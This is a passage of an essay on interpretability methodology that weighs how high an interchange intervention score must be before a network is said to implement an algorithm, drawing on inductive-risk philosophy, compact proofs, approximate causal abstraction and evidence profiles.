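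The evidence that papers fail to do this is weaker than Lin and Liu's main claim suggests. In their audit of 30 papers, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and other basic details, so they couldn't tell what the main texts contained. In a smaller audit that covered the main texts, six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions at least partially. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill such a section with standard phrases, and suggest that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and for results that would count against those assumptions.

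## Letting the use of the claim set the threshold

Whether an algorithm's remaining failures matter may depend on how people will use the claim that a network implements it. A mistake about how a network adds digits harms nobody if the network is a classroom example, but it could do serious harm if the network adds up doses of a medicine. Philosophers of science have debated since at least the 1950s whether the harm a mistake could do should affect what scientists accept.

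### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas on the costs of error

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to judge how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

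If Rudner is right, we have to know how serious a mistake would be before we can say how high IIA must be to justify "implements". Using a conventional threshold such as 0.9 leaves that judgment unstated. Rudner makes a similar point about significance levels, quoting a statistics textbook that says the usual ones became established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require weighing the consequences of a mistake, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis on behalf of both, the decision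 will be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey therefore proposed that scientists report the probability and let other people decide what to do with it.

A researcher who followed this advice would publish the IIA, its confidence interval and the intervention distribution, and wouldn't say whether the network implements the algorithm. Readers of a paper's title have different purposes, so no single threshold could suit them all.

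Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view doesn't match ordinary scientific practice. Books on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

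Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make before they accept a hypothesis. One of her examples is a 1978 study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the study's liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so much that they classified the slides by majority vote. Treating borderline cases as harmless makes dioxin look safer and can lead to weaker regulation, while treating them as cancer makes stricter regulation more likely. A regulator who sees only the final count can't reverse these decisions.

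An IIA also depends on decisions that the researcher makes and a reader can't reverse, such as which inputs to discard, whether "yes, probably" counts as a match for "yes", and which alignment maps to permit. In the experiments on Alpaca, whether one algorithm passed a threshold of 0.9 depended on how the researchers corrected for the model's ordinary mistakes. To leave the decision to users, as Jeffrey wanted, researchers would have to publish the results for each kind of swap, so that users could recalculate the score for their own purposes.

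Douglas gives another reason why scientists can't leave others to weigh the consequences of error. People treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists are partly responsible for the foreseeable harm from errors in them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, although she agrees with critics about his original argument.

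Douglas thinks researchers can ignore the practical consequences of a mistake when there is almost no chance of one, or when it would affect nothing outside the field, as in some research on beams of atoms. Much of the work on small networks that add numbers probably meets the second condition. Where the consequences do matter, she thinks they affect only how much evidence to demand, and are not themselves evidence for or against a hypothesis.

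### Deriving a threshold from gains and losses

If the true IIA is 0.93, the algorithm has a 93 percent chance of correctly predicting the result of the next swap from the same intervention distribution. Someone deciding whether to rely on that prediction can use this probability the way Jeffrey uses degrees of belief. But it isn't the probability that the network implements the algorithm. The network certainly doesn't implement it exactly, because 7 percent of the swaps are counterexamples.

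Jeffrey's rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. In his example, someone believes the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating would be as good as getting wet would be bad, the person should try the ice.

Suppose that relying on an algorithm gains B when its prediction is correct and loses L when it is wrong, both compared with not relying on it. If the score is p, the expected value is

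$$pB - (1-p)L$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

Jeffrey doesn't give this formula, but it follows directly from his rule. It produces these thresholds:

| Cost of an error, relative to the gain from a success | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 |
| 4 times as much | 0.80 |
| 9 times as much | 0.90 |
| 19 times as much | 0.95 |
| 99 times as much | 0.99 |
| 999 times as much | 0.999 |

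A threshold of 90 percent is therefore right when an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good. A researcher who applies that threshold to every network assumes that this ratio is right for every use of the claim.

Readers can also start from the score and work out how large a loss from an error it can justify. With a score of p, relying on the algorithm is worthwhile as long as the loss is less than p/(1 − p) times the gain. For 0.93, the limit is about 13 times. In the earlier example of 930 matches in 1,000 swaps, the exact interval ran from about 0.91 to 0.95, which gives limits of about 10 and 19 times. The doctor and the vet could both use a result reported this way.

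The formula is valid only if the tested interventions resemble those that occur in use. The earlier network that uses memorised answers when a is 9 passes a threshold of 0.9 on random digits. But suppose the digits come from shop prices, so that a is 9 in 60 percent of cases. The algorithm would then predict only about 45 percent of swaps correctly, even though the network had passed the threshold. A user who knew about the exception could still rely on the algorithm whenever a isn't 9, whatever its average score.

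Errors also have to cost the same. Suppose the algorithm makes 1,000 predictions. Of these, 950 are correct and gain one dollar each, 49 are wrong and cost one dollar each, and one is wrong and costs 2,000 dollars. A threshold based on the typical error would be 0.5, since that error costs as much as a correct prediction gains, but relying on the algorithm would lose 1,099 dollars overall. If L is instead the average cost of an error, about 41 dollars, the threshold rises to about 0.976 and correctly rules out relying on the algorithm. Calculating that average requires knowing which predictions fail, and IIA doesn't contain this information.

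### Prediction, editing, safety and explanation

In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues distinguish descriptive, predictive and control purposes. A description has to match what the network does on the inputs of interest, and a prediction has to hold on new kinds of input. Controlling a network requires knowing what happens when somebody changes its internal state. A high IIA is more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

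Predicting the network's answers to familiar questions may not require interchange interventions, because rival algorithms that solve the task predict those answers equally well. The difference between the algorithms could matter for unfamiliar inputs, such as larger numbers, but a high IIA on digits is only indirect evidence about those inputs, and the most direct evidence comes from testing the network on them.

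Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to be careful about such generalisation. They studied replacement networks, which are simplified networks trained to imitate parts of a language model. Researchers usually test these networks on ordinary text, but a network that matches the model there may not match it on altered text. Small changes in wording could change most of the features that a researcher would use to explain the model. Some of this instability may come from the language model itself, whose predictions also changed for some of the reworded sentences.

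Someone who wants to edit a network needs evidence about that edit. In the adding network, S takes values from 0 to 18, so no interchange intervention inserts a higher value. An editor who wants the network to add 1 to every sum would sometimes have to set S to 19, and even an IIA of 100 percent doesn't show what the network would do then. In a language model, the editor would also have to check whether the edit affects other tasks.

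The same alignment, with the same IIA, can be good enough for one edit and useless for another. Someone who only wanted to steer Llama's answers to two-digit additions could use the two directions that seemed to hold the carry. But deleting those directions hardly affected ordinary sums, so they wouldn't help someone trying to remove the model's ability to carry.

For safety, the main problem is that L can be very large. If an error does a million times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is about 0.999999. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a network meets it would take about 3 million independent swaps with no failures. For a threshold of 0.999, about 3,000 would be enough. Even 3 million swaps wouldn't help if none of them included the dangerous situations, so safety claims often need worst-case evidence.

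Jeffrey discussed Abraham Wald's minimax rule, a decision rule for cautious people that chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under the least favourable hypothesis. He considered it too pessimistic as a general policy because it amounts to assuming that nature is an opponent. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes sensible, but said that nobody had explained when. The rule seems suitable when an attacker is looking for inputs on which a network fails, because the attacker really is an opponent.

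B and L are much harder to assign values to when the purpose is to explain how a network works. A correct explanation may help other researchers design experiments, and a wrong one may waste their time, but nobody can say in advance how much. Jeffrey made this objection about scientific laws, which are relevant to so many decisions that no single value can measure the harm of wrongly accepting one. Douglas describes an alternative from the philosopher Carl Hempel, which is to judge such cases by the goals of science, including reliable and extensive knowledge. These goals are reasonable, but they don't yield a ratio from which to calculate a threshold. Unfortunately, researchers are most likely to say that a network "implements" an algorithm when their purpose is to explain how it works.

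### Judging an explanation by the guarantee it yields

If an explanation is meant to help guarantee how well a network performs, we can judge it by the guarantee it makes possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of all inputs.

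Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program calculates the minimum from the network's weights, and they showed mathematically that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

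Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part behaves in the most harmful way possible. A vague or wrong explanation leaves more room for such assumptions and so tends to produce a lower guaranteed accuracy. The table compares three of the 102 kinds of proof that Gross and colleagues tried:

| Proof | Knowledge of the network's mechanism | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
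|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | About 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | Its separate pathways | About 34 million | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | About 2 million | 0.702 |

The cubic and sub-cubic proofs are named for how their computation grows with the number of possible values. The cubic proof saves work by showing that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others. The sub-cubic proof also relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

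A user who needs at least 90 percent accuracy can rely on the cubic proof but not on the sub-cubic one, while a user who needs 99 percent has to try every input. Neither has to decide whether the network implements the algorithm, because the proof guarantees the accuracy directly. Unlike a sampled score, the guarantee covers all 16.8 million inputs, but it is an average and doesn't identify which inputs the network gets wrong.

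The proof with the best guarantee in the table tries every input and explains nothing. An explanation is useful here only because it shortens the proof. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about a billion billion inputs, too many to try. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's causal mechanism. A higher guaranteed accuracy is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a shorter proof is evidence that it is simple. But someone still has to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

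A low guarantee also doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Removing one technique for combining bounds lowered the sub-cubic proof's average guarantee from 0.702 to 0.349 for the same networks. Small unexplained errors can also accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle for larger networks. The networks they studied had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

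There is some evidence that better explanations give better guarantees. In the sub-cubic proofs, guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, even when the proofs were equally long. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn a group operation, such as modular addition. It argues that earlier explanations missed much of the networks' internal structure. The new explanation gave good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the failures to get a guarantee were also informative, because those networks turned out not to fit the explanation.

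Ladner and Althoff brought formal guarantees to language models, but only one layer at a time. Their method proves that a replacement network's output never differs from the original's by more than some amount δ across a whole region of possible inputs. They call the replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small" but don't say how small that is, so the proof limits the difference but doesn't establish how much difference is acceptable. In GPT-2, both the proven limits and the observed differences were larger in later layers. Special training reduced the proven limit for one layer's replacement by about 90 percent.

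### Explanations as surrogate models

Méloux and colleagues propose a general framework for judging explanations by their purpose. They treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. Researchers first declare which questions they want to answer, how often each kind comes up, which explanations they will consider and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

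$$R_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, A_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here μ is the distribution of questions, and $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest. For each question q, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer, $A_e(q)$ is the answer based on the explanation, and D measures the difference between them.

IIA is a special case of this framework. If every question asks "what will the network output after this swap?", and D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, then IIA equals 1 − $R_\mu$. The framework makes it easier to see how to adapt a score to a use. If the tested swaps don't resemble those that occur in use, one can change μ. If some mistakes are worse than others, such as predicting a safe answer when the network gives a dangerous one, D can penalize them more.

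Méloux and colleagues write that no choice of questions, candidate explanations and error measure is correct independently of the researcher's purpose. Once these are fixed, though, which explanation has the lowest average error is an objective fact, and researchers can be wrong about it. Two people with different purposes can therefore prefer different explanations of the same network without either making a mistake.

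A researcher could abuse this freedom by choosing questions that favour a preferred algorithm. Méloux and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't prevent this, but reporting the choice at least makes it visible. They also point out that dropping questions can't help to identify a single explanation. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, it will still answer the remaining ones perfectly, and other explanations may then do so too.

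Under the framework, researchers should report the average error of the best explanation, but the framework sets no threshold for that error. The threshold would have to come from the user's costs, as in the formula for L and B. A useful method also has to pass other tests. Méloux and colleagues would still require a comparison with null models such as randomised networks.

### The realist objection

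Realists about interpretability hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers have to discover. They can object that what a network computes can't depend on our purposes. Suppose a network has an IIA of 0.93 for some algorithm, and one company's costs give a threshold of 0.8 while a hospital's give 0.99. If implementing the algorithm meant passing the threshold, the network would implement it for the company but not for the hospital, even though the network's weights are the same in both cases.

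The natural reply is that the purpose affects only the standard for asserting the claim. In Rudner's example, the drug either contains a lethal amount of the toxic ingredient or it doesn't, and our fear of a mistake changes only how much evidence we should demand before saying the drug is safe. The company and the hospital can likewise agree on all the facts about the network and still make different decisions. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who warned against equating choosing an action with accepting a hypothesis.

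This reply answers the objection only when the facts are uncertain. More tests could reduce our uncertainty about the drug. But if the company and the hospital already know that the true score is 0.93, they won't learn anything new about it from further swaps. They know that the algorithm makes the wrong prediction in 7 percent of cases, and they disagree only about whether that is acceptable. Each can decide whether to rely on the algorithm by considering how bad an error would be, but that doesn't settle whether the network implements an algorithm that is wrong this often.

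Relying on an algorithm can be sensible even when the network certainly does not implement it. Suppose the adding network adds b and c first. Someone who believes it adds a and b first will still predict every ordinary output correctly, so for that purpose the belief passes any threshold. A realist would say the belief is still false, and a single diagnostic intervention could show this.

Méloux and colleagues favour a pragmatic view but don't think their argument requires rejecting realism. A realist who wants to find the true algorithm also needs evidence that excludes the alternatives, and so has to ask questions whose answers depend on which algorithm is the true one. A pragmatist can stop once the algorithm is reliable enough for a stated use, and can then claim only that it is reliable enough for that use, without saying that the network implements it.

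## Implementation as a matter of degree

If a company and a hospital both know that a network's score is 0.93, they may disagree only about the word "implements". One response is to stop using the word and report just that the network matches the algorithm on 93 percent of the declared swaps. On this view, saying that the network does or doesn't implement the algorithm adds nothing to that finding. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities leads to much the same practice, but for a different reason. Jeffrey was concerned with how sure people need to be, whereas this view holds that implementation itself comes in degrees.

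### The distance between an algorithm and a network

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, worked out what such degrees could be. They argue that high-level scientific models are generally only roughly right about the systems they describe. The ideal gas law is extremely useful, but it isn't an exact abstraction of the molecules because it gets the behaviour of real gases slightly wrong.

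To measure how wrong a model is, they start with a distance $d$ between two states of the high-level variables, such as the difference between two outputs. They then apply it to the two results that exact abstraction requires to be equal, one from intervening before translating and the other from translating first. The distance between the models is the largest gap that ever occurs between these results:

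$$d_\tau(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{H}) = \max_{x,\, i}\; d\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i(x)),\; \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. (The full definition also uses the most favourable translation of the inputs, but for networks that translation is normally known.) The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if the distance is at most α, so lower values are better, unlike with IIA. A distance of zero is equivalent to exact abstraction.

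Because the distance is a maximum, one bad case can determine it. If $d$ is 0 for matching outputs and 1 for different ones, a network that fails one swap in a million is as far from the algorithm as a network that fails them all. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version for inputs with known probabilities, which averages over the inputs but still takes the worst intervention. Suppose the adding network gives a wrong output whenever S is 18, which requires a and b both to be 9. Only 1 percent of random source inputs give S this value, so the IIA is 0.99. But setting S to 18 always fails, so the distance under this version is still 1.

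A third version gives the probability of an error of at least some size β, for people who don't mind small errors. These choices can reverse a ranking. Imagine one adding network whose output is 1 too high after one swap in ten, and another whose output is off by 20 after one swap in a thousand, with the errors spread evenly over the values of S:

| Measure | Often off by 1 | Rarely off by 20 |
|---|---|---|
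| Largest error | 1 | 20 |
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance of an error of 5 or more | 0 | 0.001 |
| IIA | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Beckers and colleagues think the right distance depends on the application, so they don't specify one. One researcher may care about a model's predictions of people's height and ignore its predictions of their gender, and another may do the opposite. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) objects that this makes researchers decide how important the high-level variables are when they have only just invented them. It proposes an error measure from information theory for cases where the model's use isn't yet known. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the measure still has no obvious cutoff.

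Geiger and colleagues generalised the theory so that a researcher chooses a way to compare two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the comparisons. Taking the maximum gives a worst-case measure like the one above. IIA is the special case in which the comparison is only whether the outputs match and the statistic is the average. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. For 27 + 64, the high-level model adds 20 and 60 to get 80, but the true sum is 91, which rounds down to 90. The high-level model is off by 10 whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 percent of pairs. The average error of 4.5, the largest error of 10, and the exact match rate of 55 percent are therefore all correct degrees of approximation for the same two models.

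### Why report only the score

Exact abstraction is the only point on the scale that has a special meaning in this theory, so a researcher who says that a network "implements" an algorithm at 0.9 is using a threshold that doesn't come from the theory.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made a similar case about explanations of language models in general. They noticed that researchers kept using counterexamples to show that an explanation method was unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresented how the model reached its answers. They considered this unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for a graded notion of faithfulness instead.

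Jacovi and Goldberg's argument doesn't quite work for algorithms. An algorithm can leave out most of what a network does and still accurately describe everything it covers. The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the equality task has many details that the algorithm ignores, yet the two match on every swap. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is more convincing as a prediction, since perfect scores are rare for large models on realistic tasks. They also still leave room for verdicts, because they want a definition that lets researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. That requires a cutoff, even if it varies with the use.

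Statisticians have argued about cutoffs for much longer. Many journals have treated a result as a discovery only if its p-value is below 0.05. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) argue that a stricter threshold such as 0.005 wouldn't solve the problem, which is having a threshold at all. Sorting results into two categories encourages people to think that the results differ in kind. Researchers, even trained statisticians, then mistakenly read a p-value below the threshold as showing an effect and one above it as showing none.

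The same thing can happen with IIA. Suppose two networks score 0.89 and 0.91, each on 1,000 independent swaps. Under a threshold of 0.9, only the second would count as implementing the algorithm. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.6 to 4.6 percentage points, so the data don't show that the networks differ in IIA.

A cutoff also distorts the published scores. Suppose many networks have a true score of 0.88, and researchers test each on 100 swaps and publish only scores above 0.9. About 23 percent will pass, and their average published score will be 0.92. McShane and colleagues describe this bias in published effect estimates, which tend to be too large because noisy results must be large to reach significance.

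The analogy is limited because a p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, whereas IIA estimates the size of something directly. McShane and colleagues recommend reporting estimates with their uncertainty, which supports publishing IIA with a confidence interval. But they also want no single number to take priority over the design of a study, earlier evidence and the plausibility of the proposed mechanism. A paper that only replaced "implements" with "0.93" would therefore follow just part of this advice. They also accept that cutoffs can help with decisions, for example when a firm sends an expensive offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit.

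### Clear cases and stated claims

Exact definitions of implementation do not allow degrees. Causal abstraction either holds or fails, as does the relation Chalmers defined for physical systems. Someone who says that a network implements an algorithm "to degree 0.93" is therefore using "implements" in a new sense. Defenders of degrees can admit this and reply that the old sense applies to almost no trained network.

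Yes-or-no claims can still be useful when a property comes in degrees. Height varies continuously and no single millimetre separates tall people from the rest, yet a man of two metres is clearly tall and one of a metre and a half clearly isn't. Likewise, if a part of the adding network carries only the value of a, it scores 10 percent when a researcher tests it for a + b, and it clearly doesn't carry the sum. A part that scores 100 percent on a million varied swaps, under a simple alignment map, is a very clear case of one that does.

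The paradox of the heap seems to threaten this. If a score of 1 is enough, then surely 0.999 is too. If 0.999 is enough, so is 0.998, and after 900 such steps we conclude that 0.10 is enough. Most philosophers accept that a heap differs from a single grain, and conclude that one of the steps must be wrong, although nobody can say which. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On that view, "implements" has a threshold, but no researcher could use it.

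It is therefore reasonable to say "implements" in clear cases, to deny it in others and to report only the score in between. This takes less testing than applying a sharp threshold. If a network's true score is 0.901, establishing with Hoeffding's inequality that it is above 0.9 takes about 1.8 million swaps, even though it doesn't matter whether the score is just above or just below 0.9. The boundaries of the middle range are also vague, so this approach doesn't provide a threshold either.

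Another objection is that science accumulates because researchers can take earlier claims as premises. Someone who wants to edit a network, for example, needs to be able to state that "the part at layer 5 carries a + b" and build on that claim. If every paper reports only degrees, it is unclear what later researchers can assume.

Degrees can help here because they show how uncertainty builds up. If an argument relies on five claims that each hold in 90 percent of cases, and their failures are independent, all five hold together in only 59 percent of cases. Readers would not see this if the claims were stated without degrees. "The IIA is at least 0.91 on these swaps" is also a definite claim, which a later experiment can refute. But later work can't use a score without the details that give it meaning, such as the alignment map and the way of drawing swaps.

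The wording of a claim also affects what it takes to establish it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies which claims about mechanisms finite experiments can certify. To certify that some circuit of at most k components is enough for a task, a researcher needs only one example, found by any method. Certifying that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. The paper suggests using a pilot study to estimate how much work that will take, then registering the claim and its budget before the test, as in clinical trials. Researchers can't register a bare number this way until they say what they are claiming about it.

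### Errors and malfunctions

People also say that a calculator adds even if it sometimes gives a wrong sum. In 1994, mathematicians learned that Intel's Pentium processor made division errors because five entries were missing from a table on the chip. People said that the chip implemented its division algorithm with a fault, not that it implemented the algorithm to a degree slightly below 1. Perhaps a network that scores 0.93 also implements its algorithm fully and sometimes malfunctions.

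Philosophers call such errors miscomputation, and many think a good account of computation has to allow for them. Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, holds that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of performing a computation, and that it miscomputes when it fails to perform that function. A heart that beats irregularly still has the function of pumping blood. On this account, having a function does not depend on how often the system performs it, so no success rate could serve as the threshold for having it.

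Someone still has to say what the function is. Saul Kripke illustrated the difficulty in 1982 with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same results as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a machine answers 5 to 68 + 57, it may be adding badly or computing quus correctly. Kripke thought that the physical machine alone doesn't determine which, because whether it has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended. With the Pentium, engineers could compare the chip with Intel's design.

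A trained network has no such design for its internal steps. Its developers want correct sums, so a wrong sum is an error by their standard. But they didn't ask for a and b to be added first, so a network that starts with b and c hasn't made a mistake. Wrong answers on ordinary inputs can therefore be excused as malfunctions, which is one reason to correct IIA for the network's task accuracy. If a network answers every ordinary input correctly, however, an unexpected result after a swap can't be excused in this way. The swap may have put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and nobody designed it to handle such states.

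The training process might provide a standard. Biologists say that pumping is the heart's function because it helped ancestors with hearts to survive. Similarly, if gradient descent kept a group of neurons because it carried a + b, then carrying a + b might be that group's function, and occasional failures would be malfunctions. A researcher would need evidence from training to support this claim, because it is about the history of the weights.

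Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero pointed out in 2013 that miscomputation can come from errors in specifying or designing a system, as well as from malfunction. An imperfect algorithm in a network is closer to a design error than to a malfunction. The hardware multiplies and adds exactly as the weights require, but the resulting computation differs slightly from the algorithm that the researcher proposed.

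### Two networks that score 90 percent

The argument from malfunction fits some networks much better than others with the same score. Suppose that two networks add three digits, a, b and c. The first, an erratic network, always adds a and b first, but its output is off by 1 one time in ten, both on ordinary inputs and after swaps, with no discernible pattern. The second switches between methods: it adds a and b first unless c is 9, in which case it adds b and c first. When c is 9 in the base input, the later layers don't use the part that carries a + b, so swapping that part doesn't change the output.

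| | Erratic network | Switching network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums correct | 90% | 100% |
| IIA, random digits | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| IIA, c never 9 in the base | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| IIA, c always 9 in the base | 0.90 | 0.07 |

It makes sense to say that the erratic network implements the algorithm but makes mistakes. The switching network never gives a wrong sum, so it isn't malfunctioning. It exactly implements a longer algorithm, with a branch for c = 9, and the proposed algorithm correctly describes one branch. "Implements to degree 0.9" could mean that the algorithm is nearly right everywhere or entirely right in most places.

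The two networks also differ in how much is left to explain. Listing which of 1,000 swaps failed takes about 470 bits for the erratic network, whereas a short rule about c predicts nearly all of the switching network's failures. In practice, a researcher may not be able to tell which kind they have. Trained networks are normally deterministic, so their failures aren't truly random, and a network that seems erratic may be following a rule that nobody has discovered.

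When someone does find the rule, they can state the inputs on which the algorithm holds. Jacovi and Goldberg propose this as one way to make faithfulness a matter of degree, by assessing how faithful an explanation is in each region of the input space. An explanation could then be reliable for a particular decision even if the method that produced it isn't reliable everywhere. Combined causal models go further by assigning a different algorithm to each region. For the switching network, the claim "it adds a and b first when c isn't 9" is exactly true, so it needs no degree or threshold. But the rule has to predict the results of new swaps, not just list the inputs that worked.

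### Separate errors for each step

A single score can also hide which step of an algorithm is wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network and the algorithm into matching sequences of steps and measure errors at each one. They need two translations for this. One reads the network's internal state as a value in the algorithm, and the other writes such a value back as activations. They then ask four questions about each step:

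| | This step and all earlier ones | This step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Does the algorithm, run from the input, predict the state? | Does it predict the state from the network's previous state? |
| Output | Does the output stay the same if the algorithm replaces these steps? | Does it stay the same if the algorithm replaces only this step? |

The results in the two columns can differ because errors build up across steps. If an algorithm has ten steps and each is wrong 2 percent of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to 20 percent of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that earlier work on modular addition had the kind of evidence in the right-hand column but not the kind in the left.

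Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that solves a logic puzzle. It reads ten clauses, such as "x or not y", over at most five variables, and decides whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true. The network gets 99.76 percent of the puzzles right. They found that its first block sorts the symbols into clauses and its second tries out the possible choices by brute force. The second block does this with 34 neurons that respond to different choices, and the network answers "yes" if any one of them is highly active.

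They compared two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of choices and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them works. The other uses a decision tree, which allows some choices to make a neuron less active. These are the error rates, given as the upper ends of 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Description of the neurons | Internal state wrong | Output changed |
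|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at outputs would choose the simple lists, although they are much worse at predicting what the neurons do. The final step probably hides many of the lists' mistakes, because one wrongly predicted neuron doesn't change the output if another leads to the same answer. Palumbo and colleagues criticise IIA for not testing internal representations directly. IIA does depend on the internal state, since swaps change that state, but it measures only the effects that reach the output.

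Reporting errors separately also requires choices, such as which values to count as equal. The description of the first block is right on every test puzzle if "x or y" and "y or x" count as the same clause, but its error is 84.9 percent if the order matters. In a network for modular addition, one step had an error of 100 percent when the researchers rounded its values to one decimal place, and about 0.03 percent when they treated values with the same later effects as equal. They admit that the more lenient comparison makes the test of internal states less informative. Their definition calls a description ε-accurate if none of its error rates is above ε, which reduces the table to its largest error rate, and they don't say how small ε should be.

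### Profiles of evidence

Some researchers would report several kinds of evidence side by side, not only error rates. *Mechanistic Validity*, the anonymous guide with the 0.9 threshold, recommends this on its home page. It distinguishes five kinds of validity, which cover, for example, whether the claim is falsifiable, whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, whether the finding carries over to other models and whether the measurement is reliable. The resulting pattern shows which kinds have support, and it can differ greatly between two circuits with the same faithfulness score.

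*MechRL* (2026) gives a practical reason for such profiles. It trains a program to find circuits by rewarding it for faithfulness, but the program may find circuits that earn the reward without being the real mechanism. The paper therefore also checks whether a circuit contains the components that human researchers had identified, whether the behaviour collapses without it, and whether a random circuit of the same size does worse. The first check depends on the published circuits being right. The published circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so a new circuit that differs from it could be an improvement.

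*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) turns the profile into a checklist, with tests on held-out data, comparisons with null models and repetition with different random seeds. In its example, an explanation of a circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences met most of the criteria. But nobody had repeated the search from different starting points or explored what happens when two components are tied for removal, so the circuit might be one of several equally good ones, and even a very high faithfulness score wouldn't have revealed that.

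Every item on a checklist needs a yes or no, so a checklist can replace one threshold with seven. The audit avoids part of the problem by checking only whether an explanation provides clear evidence on each point, but someone still has to judge what is clear. *Mechanistic Validity* holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of support. Applying that rule requires comparing, say, a modest effect size with a shaky replication, which have no common scale. Profiles also take more work to produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends evaluating methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, but warns that doing all of this could take too many resources for large studies.

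Without a common scale, a profile can rank two explanations only if one is at least as good as the other in every respect. The two descriptions of the puzzle network don't meet that condition, because the simple lists are better for predicting its answers and the decision trees are better for understanding what its neurons respond to.
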